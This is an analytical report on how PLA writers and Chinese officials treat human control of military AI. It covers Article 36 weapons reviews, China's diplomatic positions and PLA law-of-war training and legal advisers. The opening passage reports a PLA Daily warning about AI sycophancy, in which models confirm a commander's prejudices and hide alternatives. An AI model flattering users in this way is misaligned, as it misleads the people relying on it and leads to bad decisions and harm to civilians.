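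A newer worry is that AI could distort a commander's judgment. In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* article warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. According to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), the article said such models could confirm a commander's prejudices and hide alternatives, making miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. The article mentions harm to civilians, but it mainly argues that sycophantic AI could lead to bad decisions.

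The sycophancy warning shows that at least some people writing for the PLA understand that a human approval step isn't enough to keep humans in command. Suppose a commander already suspects that a warehouse holds enemy missiles and asks an AI system to assess it. If the system emphasizes the trucks outside and leaves out the evidence of civilian deliveries, the commander still makes the final decision but is much less able to make it well.

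This kind of distrust mostly leads people to try to improve the systems. The writers in Bresnick's study recommended better data, tougher testing and common technical standards. Some wanted more autonomy, because a drone that can act alone depends less on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

### Civilians, the law and the right to fire

Legal and ethical arguments appear in PLA writing, and a few are quite direct. In a 2021 *PLA Daily* debate that Metcalf describes, an author named Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat. Another author, Hong, replied that humans must keep the "right to fire". Hong cited the civilians killed by American drones and argued that fighting from a distance makes wars easier to start and weakens moral limits. Hong based the argument on the law of war and did not mention the Party. The column endorsed neither view.

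Hong's choice of example can be read two ways, and we can't tell from the text alone which is right. Criticizing American drone strikes is useful propaganda, and the PLA has other outlets for it. Wang and colleagues report that an official PLA social media account strongly criticized Google for loosening its limits on military AI in 2025, and that the PLA warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". But if PLA authors raise sensitive concerns by discussing foreigners, as Metcalf says, the article may also be a safe way to warn the PLA about its own drones.

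Rong and Hu both worked at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, a major general, designed its first large computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), published in *PLA Daily*, they asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, should have the authority to fire weapons. They wrote that withholding this authority would make AGI much less able to deter an enemy, but granting it would let machines decide whether people live or die.

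They did not directly answer the question about firing, though they later concluded that AI must remain under human control. They reasoned that AI can inherit bias from the people who train it, that people may misuse it on impulse, and that nobody can hand over all ethical and political questions to a machine. Their discussion is more informative than general praise for human judgement because they named a military advantage that human control might sacrifice. But they did not say the PLA should give up a particular weapon because the law requires it.

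The clearest legal language comes from a July 2025 *PLA Daily* article about humanoid robots, written by three authors. According to Dang, in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, the article warned that widespread use of armed humanoids could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. It also said that such robots violate the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Taken literally, that rule would forbid every armed robot, including many that the PLA wants.

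The authors asked for "ethical and legal research" and, in Dang's account, proposed no ban or delay. Their concern about charges and condemnation could reflect respect for the law, fear of embarrassment, or both. Just over a year later, in August 2026, *PLA Daily* called on researchers to move robotics technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster, Baptista reported for Reuters. The two articles don't contradict each other, since an army can study the ethics of a weapon while developing it, but the later one gives no sign that the earlier warning had slowed development.

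### The pull towards speed

Articles about winning far outnumber those calling for restraint. During the period that Wang and colleagues studied, *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. One major general wrote that intelligent systems could enable "instant kills". In April 2026, after the United States used AI extensively in its war with Iran, a *PLA Daily* commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, according to an earlier article by Liu (2026).

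Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote in an August 2026 issue of the leading military journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. This account comes from InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decision-making by humans and machines, with software helping commanders process information and plan.

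Zhu's proposal seems to conflict with the promise that commanders decide, but whether it does depends on which decisions Zhu meant. Software could automatically assign drones to search areas or choose which radar should track an aircraft, while an officer still approved every attack. Software could also choose the targets. The phrase "automate decision-making" was translated from Chinese into English and then Ukrainian, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what Zhu meant. The summary includes no legal limit on the automation Zhu wanted.

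Morris and colleagues found calls for human supervision alongside calls for greater autonomy in PLA writing from early 2026. PLA authors can hold both views because the terms "final authority" and "in the loop" don't specify which decisions they cover.

### Which reason dominates

Distrust of the technology is the most common reason for keeping humans in command that these authors explain at any length. It appears in Bresnick's 59 articles, the problems that Wang and colleagues describe and the warning about sycophancy. The belief that humans and machines decide better together is closely related, since both concern how well the military fights. If Lim is right, *PLA Daily* may mention responsibility more often, but authors can use the word without saying what kind of responsibility they mean.

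PLA authors give legal and ethical reasons for restraint less often. Hong's article and the one on humanoid robots give such reasons to a domestic audience, but articles like these tend to end with a general principle or a call for research. Wang and colleagues identified three groups of problems: poor data and algorithms, officers who don't understand AI, and new vulnerabilities. The law of armed conflict was not among them, although their study focused on combat and logistics and might have missed articles by military lawyers.

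Party command is the hardest explanation to rank. Authors rarely give it as a reason for keeping humans in charge of AI, but they have little need to defend what no officer may publicly question. Its absence is therefore weaker evidence that it matters little than the absence of a legal argument, which authors are free to make. Concern for China's image explains the least, because most readers of *PLA Daily* are serving personnel. It explains the attacks on American conduct better than the long technical articles about unreliable software.

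### Fewer experienced commanders

Lim sees a contradiction between the promise to keep humans in command and Xi's purge of the people who would exercise that command. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, and cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

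Sam Bresnick and two colleagues argued in *Foreign Affairs* that leaders who don't trust their officers may use AI decision support to compensate for them. Lim replies that *PLA Daily* has consistently rejected the idea of machines replacing commanders. If Xi is using AI to compensate for officers he doesn't trust, he is imposing it against the PLA's stated position.

The purge threatens the quality of human control more than it contradicts the promise to keep humans in command. If commanders should decide because their judgement is better than a machine's, losing the most experienced ones weakens the case for human control. But if they should decide because someone must take responsibility, a newly promoted general can do that as well as a veteran. Lim finds the argument from responsibility throughout the newspaper, and the phrases Lim searched for refer to commanders or humans in general,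 without mentioning experience.

Lim's point has other limits. The PLA lacked recent combat experience before the purge, and the officers who would approve individual drone strikes probably rank far below those who disappeared. The harm may also be temporary. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* forecasts that readiness will suffer for the next few years while the force becomes more politically reliable. An analysis from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, suggests that Xi will probably promote younger generals who may be more honest and more compliant.

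Lim's argument about information is more convincing. Officers who have watched their superiors vanish may report whatever seems safe, and AI systems that use their reports will then rely on false information. *PLA Daily* articles mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to data quality, but none that connected bad data to the pressures of the purge. Anyone who wrote one would have to blame Xi's campaign, so the lack of such articles doesn't prove that officers haven't noticed the connection.

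This danger applies mainly to software that relies on human reports, such as assessments of whether a brigade is ready to fight. As Lim notes, a program that finds ships in satellite images is much less exposed to it. A commander could therefore receive accurate targets but a badly inflated account of the forces available to attack them.

The purge also shows that Party command isn't always a reason to keep more humans involved. Under what the PLA calls the Chairman Responsibility System, all major military decisions go through Xi personally, according to Small Wars Journal. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that undermining this system was one of the official accusations against Zhang and Liu. A leader who distrusts his generals has good reason to insist that a human decides whether to start a war, but less reason to want thousands of junior officers using their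 own discretion. He might prefer software that carries out his orders exactly. Party command therefore better explains why humans control major decisions than why a person would approve every strike.

### Intent and compliance

*PLA Daily* is some evidence of the PLA's intent because its editors print only what the PLA has authorized. For more than eight years they have told serving soldiers, in Chinese, that a commander must have the final say. The PLA would be unlikely to send its officers this message if it wanted them to welcome weapons that no human controls. A sustained change in the message, such as articles explaining why commanders need not approve attacks, would be a useful warning that the PLA's intent may have changed.

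Outsiders can't tell from the articles whether anyone follows the principle. Suppose a drone has a setting that lets it attack by itself after losing its radio link. A crew could read every *PLA Daily* article on human command and still switch the setting on. Outsiders would need the regulations for that drone to know whether the crew had broken a rule, and records of what happened to crews who broke it to know whether the rule was enforced. In 2022 Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI.

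The ambitious articles are also an unreliable guide to what the PLA does in practice. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up combat decisions. A general who calls for automated decisions may be describing a system already in use, asking for one, or repeating a slogan that helps an article get published.

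## Legal review of new weapons in China

International law requires states to check whether a new weapon is legal before their troops receive it, and China accepted this duty in 1983. A weapon is easiest to change at this stage, when engineers can still add a recall button and commanders have not yet planned battles around it. No public record shows Chinese lawyers sending an AI weapon back to its designers, but it is hard to tell what that lack of evidence means.

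### One sentence in a treaty

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

The wording covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, so a government could not exclude AI targeting software merely because it doesn't fire. It could still argue that a program for sorting images is ordinary office equipment. The duty begins when a state studies a weapon, possibly years before the first delivery. It also applies to weapons bought abroad, so a country that has joined the Protocol must itself review the Chinese drones it buys.

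According to a Chinese-language fact sheet from the ICRC, the Protocol doesn't specify how to judge a weapon's legality, so each state must make its own arrangements. Some have set up committees, usually with members from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry. Others assign reviews to a department of the defence ministry or to the military lawyers of one service. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its findings, or even to announce that it has a reviewer.

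### Reviewing a loitering munition

The loitering munition that hunts radar trucks shows what a reviewer would have to do. *Legal regulation of AI weapons*, the ICRC blog post that offers a Chinese perspective, lists four tests for a new weapon:

- **Specific bans.** The reviewer checks treaties on particular weapons, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The munition carries ordinary explosive, so it passes.
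- **Needless harm.** The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A small explosive warhead probably passes this test too.
- **Indiscriminate attacks.** The reviewer asks whether the weapon is likely to have indiscriminate effects. For the munition, the answer depends on how well its software recognizes radar trucks.
- **The Martens Clause.** This clause protects people in cases that no treaty covers, by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". Reviewers could easily disagree about what it requires of a machine that chooses whom to kill.

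A reviewer can settle the question about explosives from a drawing, but needs trials to measure how often the software mistakes a farmer's truck for a radar truck. To be 95% confident that the software makes this mistake less than once in 100 encounters with farm trucks, testers need about 300 such encounters in a row without a mistake. The test conditions must also resemble those of the war in which the PLA would use the munition. Results from a dry training range may not hold in snow, or when the enemy disguises its radar trucks as farm vehicles.

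The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) warned that autonomous weapons are hard to review, partly because such testing has to cover both the weapon's performance and the risk that people will lose control of it. SIPRI thought that because these reviews are technically demanding and expensive, states have a strong incentive to cooperate and share information.

*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) explains that a reviewer can restrict a weapon's use in circumstances where it can't comply with the law predictably and reliably, rather than approving or banning it outright. The lawyers might approve the munition for empty desert but forbid its use near farms. They might also require a smaller search area or a shorter flight. Any of these limits would count as a legal concern changing practice, provided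 that the PLA would not have imposed it anyway for technical reasons.

A lawyer who first sees a weapon when it is ready for delivery will face pressure to approve it, because rejection would waste years of work. Liao (2022), a military judge in Taiwan's defence ministry, recommended that lawyers and technical staff work together on weapons development, and proposed borrowing from the American two-stage review system.

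### When the software changes after approval

A rifle stays much the same for decades after it passes a review, but the munition's software might change in a week. Suppose engineers retrain it to recognize radar trucks under camouflage nets, and it then starts to mistake hay wagons under tarpaulins for radar trucks. The warhead and airframe are the same, but the reviewers need new trials because the original ones no longer show how often the munition will attack the wrong thing.

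Governments have discussed when a modified weapon needs a legal review in the CCW's expert group. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December 2025, recommends that states review any change that significantly alters how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. The retrained software would need a review under this recommendation.

A weapon that learns during a mission is harder to review because nobody can test in advance the version it will become. The draft would have states prevent such a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. In effect, reviewers would approve the weapon within fixed limits and rely on those limits holding.

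The draft only recommends legal reviews, although many states already have a duty to conduct them, as activists told the expert group on 4 March 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the machine-generated transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The December draft is therefore better evidence of what governments were discussing than of what they finally accepted.

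### What China has signed and legislated

China is bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September 1983, and the Protocol took effect for China on 14 March 1984, according to an editor's note in the Chinese text on the Quanzhou city government's website. The note records one reservation, to Article 88(2) on extradition, and none to Article 36.

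Chinese domestic law is much vaguer. The National Defense Law affirms a duty to observe the treaties and agreements that China has joined. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026) identifies this clause as Article 70 and interprets it as bringing China's obligations under the law of armed conflict into domestic law. Even under that interpretation, the clause would not create a review system. China would still have to appoint reviewers, decide when they see a weapon and give them the power to delay it.

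The PLA's equipment regulations are more likely to contain such rules. Xi Jinping signed an order issuing revised regulations on military equipment research, and they took effect on 1 March 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised rules on military equipment research* (2025), the regulations contain 49 articles in eight chapters and cover quality control, costs, acceptance procedures, support measures, safety and confidentiality. That list doesn't include legal review, but it comes from a short news report, and a legal check could be part of the acceptance procedures, which determine whether the PLA takes a developer's product.

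China requires official approval before a company sells an armed drone abroad, and Mako notes that sellers need certificates identifying the buyer and the intended use. This licensing doesn't replace a legal review of the weapon, because it mainly controls who gets the drone. An official could confirm that the buyer is a recognized government without checking whether the drone can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

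### What China has told other governments

In the December 2016 position paper, which AGORA reproduces in full, Chinese diplomats wrote that national legal reviews of new weapons could play a positive role but could not resolve the concerns about lethal autonomous weapons, because reviews vary from state to state and their results "have no binding legal force". They therefore argued for a treaty on the use of such weapons.

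The criticism has merit. If one government finds the munition lawful, its neighbours have no obligation to agree and usually no means of checking. The argument also went against using national reviews as an alternative to a treaty, which was a popular proposal. In April of the same year, Minor (2016) noted in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that several states had suggested such reviews as a basis for dealing with these weapons. Minor welcomed better and wider reviews, and wanted states to share their procedures.

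The 2016 paper doesn't describe China's own reviews. The diplomats could have strengthened their argument by explaining what Chinese reviewers had tried to test and why it proved difficult. They may have considered this information secret, or not had it, since foreign ministries don't necessarily follow weapons development closely.

In 2022 China moved towards letting each government decide more for itself. Its working paper asked states to enhance "self-restraint" in research and development, and to decide on their own measures and means of implementation according to their national situation. It did not mention Article 36. China also supported exchanges between governments through case studies, workshops and discussions of practice. The paper did not describe how the PLA reviews weapons, though that would have been an obvious contribution to such exchanges.

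China's November 2025 working paper stated that the country had "faithfully fulfilled its obligations under the Convention" and submitted its national reports on time. The Convention is the CCW, but the duty to review weapons comes from a separate treaty, Additional Protocol I, so a government could file every CCW report on time without having reviewed any weapons.

In a short statement at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Chinese delegate welcomed the expert group's report and supported further rules for emerging technologies. The delegate didn't mention China's weapons reviews.

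### The search for a Chinese reviewer

Chinese-language searches for 新武器法律审查 ("legal review of new weapons") and 武器装备法律审查 ("legal review of weapons and equipment") found no named PLA review body, no written procedure and no completed review. They mainly returned foreign guidance and the Taiwanese article by Liao.

One result was a Chinese edition of the ICRC's guide for reviewers, originally published in English as *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006). The guide covers which weapons to review, bans on particular weapons, and general rules that apply to all weapons. The PLA's lawyers could therefore consult detailed instructions in their own language, so ignorance is a poor explanation for not having a review. But the translation doesn't show that anyone followed the instructions.

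The contents list of a Chinese textbook, *Fundamentals of Military Law* (2019), has no heading that mentions a review of new weapons. It has one section on the legal system for training, equipment management and logistics, and another on restrictions on the means and methods of warfare. The missing heading is weak evidence that China has no such review, because the subject could easily fit inside either section, and textbook writers sometimes leave out things that governments do.

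These searches could have missed a review system. The PLA could have an internal directive, or assign reviews to an office whose name doesn't include the words "legal review". Chinese specialists could also have described the system in a journal that search engines don't index. Finding nothing is fairly good evidence that China doesn't advertise a review system, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't have one.

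The Chinese perspective on the ICRC blog also identifies no Chinese reviewer, although it explains Article 36 in detail. It calls on states to develop national procedures, "in particular transparency mechanisms", and to provide legal advisers to the people who design and program AI weapons. It also says that countries advanced in AI should set an example. Since China is one of those countries, this reads like a request to Beijing, but it could equally be aimed at Washington.

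### Mako's "compliance by design" test

Mako's June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute is the most direct attempt to judge whether legal rules shape Chinese weapons during development. Mako asks whether developers address legal concerns early, in technical form, and with evidence that others can verify. "Compliance by design" means building the law's requirements into a weapon from the earliest stage, as technical features that can be checked. For the loitering munition, these features might include an abort function, a confidence threshold below which the software may not attack, and a log that explains each choice of target.

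Mako first applies this test to armed drones built for export. Manufacturers emphasize the drones' precision and say that humans control them. Mako finds little in public documents to show that designers included target discrimination, abort functions or auditable checks on proportionality from the start. He thinks customers' demands and operational needs shaped the drones' limited autonomy more than legal caution did.

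Mako is more worried about targeting software. The PLA has quickly moved commercial AI into its command networks and tools that combine data from many sensors. He found little public information about lawyers examining this software at the design stage, and thinks the PLA has put sensor speed ahead of verifiable legal safeguards. He concludes that China formally accepts its legal obligations but puts rapid modernization under Party control ahead of them, which produces "selective and non-auditable integration".

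"Non-auditable" is well supported, because outsiders can't inspect the design records. "Subordinated" is a much stronger claim, because it means that developers chose speed over legal safeguards when the two conflicted. Mako doesn't describe any case in which this happened. He relies mostly on safeguards being hard to find in public sources, and on the incentives created by the AI race and by China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work.

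Those incentives are real, but they don't distinguish China very well. The Pentagon also wants AI quickly, as the January 2026 memo on removing bureaucratic barriers shows. Mako admits that China's central control could also have the opposite effect, because the Party could in theory impose one legal standard on every laboratory and factory. He thinks the Party's other priorities make this unlikely, which is plausible but still a prediction rather than a record of what the Party has done.

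Mako's benchmark is also stricter than the treaty. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon would be lawful, but not to provide explainable logs or software that outsiders can audit. The PLA could comply with Article 36 by running honest trials of the munition and banning its use near farms, but still fail Mako's benchmark because the safeguard was a rule for the crew. It could also install a sophisticated abort function without any legal review of the weapon.

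Public material doesn't mention strong protections for civilians, which still slightly favours Mako's view but comes nowhere near proving it. Companies selling drones want to make them look good, and Chinese manufacturers already advertise precision and human control. If their drones also had strong protections for civilians, one might expect the manufacturers to advertise those too. But a buyer worried about jamming or cost might not care about such protections, and describing them in detail could help an enemy defeat the system.

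### How much the silence means

China's silence about legal reviews of new weapons is less telling because most other governments don't publish their reviews either. The exact number of states that conduct them is unknown. Article 36 doesn't require governments to report, so any count would include only states that chose to disclose their reviews. Sanders and Copeland described state practice in 2020 as limited and found no standard methods or protocols for reviewing autonomous weapons.

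Some governments explain how they review new weapons. In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) answered a SIPRI questionnaire about its reviews, cited sources, and said it intended to make the answers public. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 doesn't bind it. China is bound by Article 36 but hasn't published a comparable account. The U.S. example shows that a major military power can describe its reviews without apparently seeing this as a security threat.

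Outsiders can't learn from a published procedure how the reviewers ruled on a particular weapon. Governments have stronger reasons to hide those findings than the procedure itself. A report that a munition fails in snow would help a lawyer, but also an enemy planning a winter campaign. The expert group acknowledged this problem in its draft, which encouraged only a voluntary exchange of review practices and allowed for national security and commercial secrets. It would be unfair to treat China's failure to publish individual findings as a sign of unusual contempt for the law.

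In an earlier article for the Lieber Institute, from March 2026, Mako drew a comparison less damaging to China. He criticized Beijing for revealing very little about its weapons reviews, but found other major powers similarly secretive about their autonomous weapons. By June he was emphasizing that Western reviews are more institutionalized and more open to outside scrutiny. The two positions are compatible because Western governments may describe their review process while keeping the weapons themselves secret, whereas China keeps both secret.

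The more secretive China is about weapons reviews, the less a lack of public evidence suggests that the PLA has no review system. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the PLA has such a system. If a real system had only a 30% chance of becoming publicly known, finding no trace of one would raise the probability that none exists from 50% to about 59%. If the chance of discovery were 80%, the probability would rise to about 83%.

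The lower discovery rate seems closer to the truth, because the PLA publishes little about its internal procedures. But China's diplomats have spent years presenting China as responsible about military AI, and naming a review office would be an easy way to support that claim. They haven't named one, which is somewhat more suspicious than ordinary military secrecy would be.

### No review, a weak review or a hidden one

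The evidence above could support three different claims, which critics of China often fail to distinguish. The first is that China has no legal review of new weapons. That would put it in breach of Article 36, because it has developed or bought new weapons since 1984. The public record is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish it. An official admission would be strong evidence, as would testimony from Chinese developers that no lawyer ever examined their work.

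Another claim is that China's review is weak. Military lawyers might see the munition only after the PLA had ordered it, rely on the manufacturer's trials, or lack the authority to delay delivery. Mako's argument about speed is a reason to suspect something like this. But a reviewer's position inside the military doesn't by itself show weakness, because the ICRC fact sheet describes this as one of the normal arrangements. To show that a review was weak, one would need to know what the lawyers saw, what they objected to, and whether anyone acted on their objections.

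The third claim is that China reviews new weapons but outsiders can't see the reviews. Such reviews might be careful, or they might be a formality. The evidence best supports only the claim that outsiders can't see a review. They can't identify a Chinese reviewer, so they can't tell whether one exists or how good the reviews are. Public critics should claim no more than that, because Beijing could refute the accusation that "China doesn't review its weapons" by producing a single file.

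China could reduce the uncertainty without revealing how any weapon works. It could name the office responsible for reviews, say at what stages it examines a weapon, and explain whether a software update triggers another review. Mako suggests that Chinese and Western military lawyers discuss these practices, and China expressed support for exchanges in 2022, which makes it easier for other governments to propose such discussions. Disclosing that reviewers had once rejected a weapon or restricted its use would be more informative, even if the PLA withheld the weapon's name.

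Countries that buy Chinese drones could also provide evidence. Those that have joined the Protocol have to review the drones themselves, and they can ask the manufacturer for test results before they pay. If several buyers reported that Chinese companies had no results to show, the case that China's review is missing or weak would become much stronger.

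## Law-of-armed-conflict training and legal advisers in the PLA

Even a careful legal review of a weapon can't determine how soldiers will use it, so they must be able to recognize an unlawful attack or ask someone who can. The PLA has told foreigners several times, mostly between 2004 and 2018, how it teaches the law of armed conflict. It has said much less about what its military lawyers do when officers plan a strike.

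### Two duties, and why they matter for AI

Articles 82 and 83 of Additional Protocol I bind China. Article 83 requires states to spread knowledge of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol as widely as possible, in peace and war, and to include them in military instruction. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level".

Article 82 leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they use legal advisers. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, some appoint advisers at nearly every level of command, while others keep them at the headquarters of large formations or call on them only as needed. In peacetime the advisers mainly help with teaching. In war they give opinions on current and planned operations, but the commander makes the decisions and remains responsible for them.

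Neither article mentions AI, but both matter more when a person has to approve or reject a target selected by a machine. Suppose a PLA drone correctly identifies a missile launcher beside a clinic full of patients. An operator who has learned only how the software works will confirm the identification and approve the strike, while one who has learned the law will also ask how many patients the explosion might kill and whether the drone could wait until the launcher drives away.

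Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports a warning from General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command. Murray recalled that a lawyer had always stood with him at the map board, but said that in a future war of long-range missiles and swarming robots, commanders would not have 30 seconds to gather there. If Murray is right, lawyers will have to do most of their work before the fighting starts, by helping to set limits on what a weapon may attack and by teaching the people who operate it. Ordinary legal training is therefore relevant to AI weapons even if it never mentions them.

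### What the PLA said it taught

In June 2004 the PLA and the ICRC held a seminar in Xi'an for officers from 19 countries. Two PLA officers explained there how the PLA taught the law of armed conflict. Senior Colonel Zhang Gongxian coordinated this teaching at the General Political Department, then the Party's organization inside the PLA. Major General Liu Jiaxin ran the Xi'an Political Academy, the PLA's main centre for the subject. The organizers published both officers' talks with *ICRC's Role in LoAC Training Activities Worldwide* by Sénéchaud, the ICRC official in charge of relations with armed forces.

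Liu said that nearly 1,000 officers took the academy's course each year, and that nearly 100 military lawyers and other legal staff trained there. These are small numbers for a force of more than two million, but other academies taught the law too. Zhang mentioned a compulsory course for future regiment and division commanders, and one on the law of war at sea at the Dalian Naval Academy. The PLA had also distributed handbooks and soldiers' cards on the law.

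Zhang's description of exercises is better evidence than the class sizes. Units practised setting up posts to collect, protect and treat prisoners of war, while a separate group checked how the troops behaved towards civilians and their property. If this happened as Zhang described, the law had changed soldiers' exercises as well as their lectures. But these drills are for troops who meet prisoners and villagers face to face. A drone operator has to decide whether to destroy a truck seen on a screen, and neither officer described an exercise in which someone cancelled a strike to spare civilians. The PLA had produced a disc on legal issues in map exercises, which may have included such problems.

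Liu wanted officers to believe that obeying the law would help them win. The academy taught this through ancient Chinese battles. In one, a ruler clung to outdated rules of combat and lost. In another, a ruler kept a promise to withdraw his troops and won. This is a sensible way to reach sceptical officers, but it doesn't prepare them for cases where sparing civilians means letting a valuable target escape.

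The General Political Department ran the PLA's programme. Sénéchaud advised armed forces to give the job to their operations directorate instead, because separate legal departments tended to lose touch with the chain of command. Putting the political department in charge probably helped the training reach ordinary soldiers, who all receive political education, but it may have given the staff who plan attacks less contact with the law.

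Some of the other activities mainly tested or spread general knowledge. The Chinese government's *Recent measures taken by China to disseminate and implement international humanitarian law*, a report to the UN, lists two large military quiz contests on the CCW's protocol on mines, held in 2006 and 2007. According to the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (2018), the PLA's Academy of Military Science helped organize a conference in Beijing on the law of armed conflict and peacekeeping in November 2011, with about 90 participants from 23 countries.

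### A Chinese officer's assessment, and the years since

*The PLA and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), published by the Stockholm think tank ISDP, gives an assessment from inside the PLA. Wang Wenjuan, who wrote it, was a lieutenant colonel at the Academy of Military Science and had specialized in military law, according to ISDP's profile *Wang Wenjuan*. The paper claimed "remarkable results" and stated that the main treaties had become integral parts of PLA education and training. It also called for the PLA to put more of the law into its own regulations and to strengthen practical education and training.

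The criticism is more informative than the praise, because a serving officer writing for foreigners had an incentive to make the PLA look good. The criticism also concerns the two things a drone operator would most need: rules that turn treaty language into orders, and practice in applying them. The PLA may have fixed both problems in the 13 years since.

The best-known event of this period was a workshop for senior officers that the PLA and the ICRC jointly hosted in Xi'an from 22 to 27 September 2014. According to the ICRC's *China* (2014), it would include practical case studies and virtual training tools. Nearly 60 officers from 57 countries came, according to the ICRC's *Malaysia*, an article about one of the participants, so very few of them can have been Chinese. The workshop shows that the PLA was willing to be associated with the law of armed conflict in front of foreign officers,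 which also suited China's image, but it can't have trained much of the PLA.

Later evidence is limited. In 2017, 50 lecturers and researchers, some of them from military academies, attended an ICRC course in Beijing. From 8 to 11 May 2018, the PLA's National Defense University and the ICRC ran a workshop in Shanghai on the law of armed conflict at sea. Around 30 senior officers from 19 countries attended, according to the ICRC's *China* (2018). CCAS's *China-PLA* (2018) reports that a PLA major general at the workshop called promoting this law an important part of the PLA's "political tasks", which suggests that the subject still belonged to political work 14 years after the Xi'an seminar. A book chapter, *Humanitarianism in Chinese Traditional Military Ethics and International Humanitarian Law Training* (2019), examined how the PLA applies the law and linked it to older Chinese military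 ethics, as Liu's academy had done.

The Shanghai workshop is the most recent PLA training event found in searches. The PLA may have cut back its training since then, or just stopped publicizing it. A yearbook of state practice had separate entries on military teaching and legal advisers in its 2012 report on China, but the contents list of *Correspondents' Reports* (2016) has only "Legislation" and "Oral Statements". The missing entries could equally be due to the narrower format or a decline in training.

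### What the legal advisers do

The PLA has many people with legal titles. By June 2012 it had 268 legal adviser divisions, over 1,600 consultation stations, over 1,400 army lawyers and over 24,000 legal consultants, according to a Chinese newspaper article on the army's judicial administration and legal services cited by Zhu Lijiang (2012) in *Correspondents' Reports*. There were about 17 consultants for every lawyer, so we can infer little from the number of consultants about expert advice to commanders.

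Around the time of a Party meeting in October 2014, the PLA announced that it would add legal advisers to lower units. Zeng Zhiping, a Chinese military law expert, said in the South China Morning Post's *PLA adds legal advisers to lower ranks* that until then only brigade commanders and more senior officers had legal consultants. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 24,000 consultants two years earlier, unless most of them did not advise commanders.

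The sources best document the legal advisers' work on discipline and domestic law. Zeng thought that advisers could stop junior units from blindly following an ambitious general into a coup. He also wanted a lawful basis for domestic deployments, such as sending a platoon to help after a disaster. These reasons fit Party command over the army much better than they fit concern for enemy civilians.

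*Ruling the PLA According to Law* (Finder, 2015) describes similar priorities in a reform plan that the Central Military Commission issued in February 2015. The commission did not publish the plan, so Finder relied on official summaries and press reports. The plan called for more legal advisers, a common legal syllabus for all branches of the military, and legal review of major decisions by the Party committees that lead PLA units. It repeatedly stressed the Party's leadership and aimed to curb corruption and abuse of power. According to Finder, it also required military operations to comply with legal rules, which could in principle include the law of armed conflict. Finder says nothing about choosing targets.

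The PLA also trains its people in the "legal warfare" that Kania described, which uses legal argument against an opponent. A 2004 PLA textbook, which a US Air Force institute translated in May 2026, says that law can't kill an enemy directly but can "weaken the enemy's combat effectiveness", The Washington Times (2026) reported. In the Lieber Institute's *LOAC and Information Warfare in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), Aurel Sari expects China to accuse its opponents of war crimes in any future conflict in the region. Sari notes that China has helped lead a global initiative supporting the law of armed conflict since 2024, and that this demands little of China because the initiative doesn't require it to restrain any particular operation.

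Teaching officers to argue this way doesn't necessarily make them worse at obeying the law. Someone who can explain why an American strike was disproportionate should be able to recognize a disproportionate Chinese one. But a course on legal warfare is no evidence that students learn to apply the same standard to their own targets. A count of officers who have studied "the law of war" may also include people who studied it mainly for use in legal warfare.

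The evidence is weakest on whether legal advisers influence targeting. Zhang said in 2004 that the 60 to 80 lawyers who attended a class each year would, in wartime, advise their commanders "in the planning of operations", which is the role that Article 82 describes. Zhu reported that by 2012 legal advisers had accompanied Chinese forces on joint exercises with Russia and on naval patrols off Somalia. Neither source describes the advice the lawyers gave. On an anti-piracy patrol, a lawyer might spend more time on how to detain suspects than on whether a missile strike would be proportionate.

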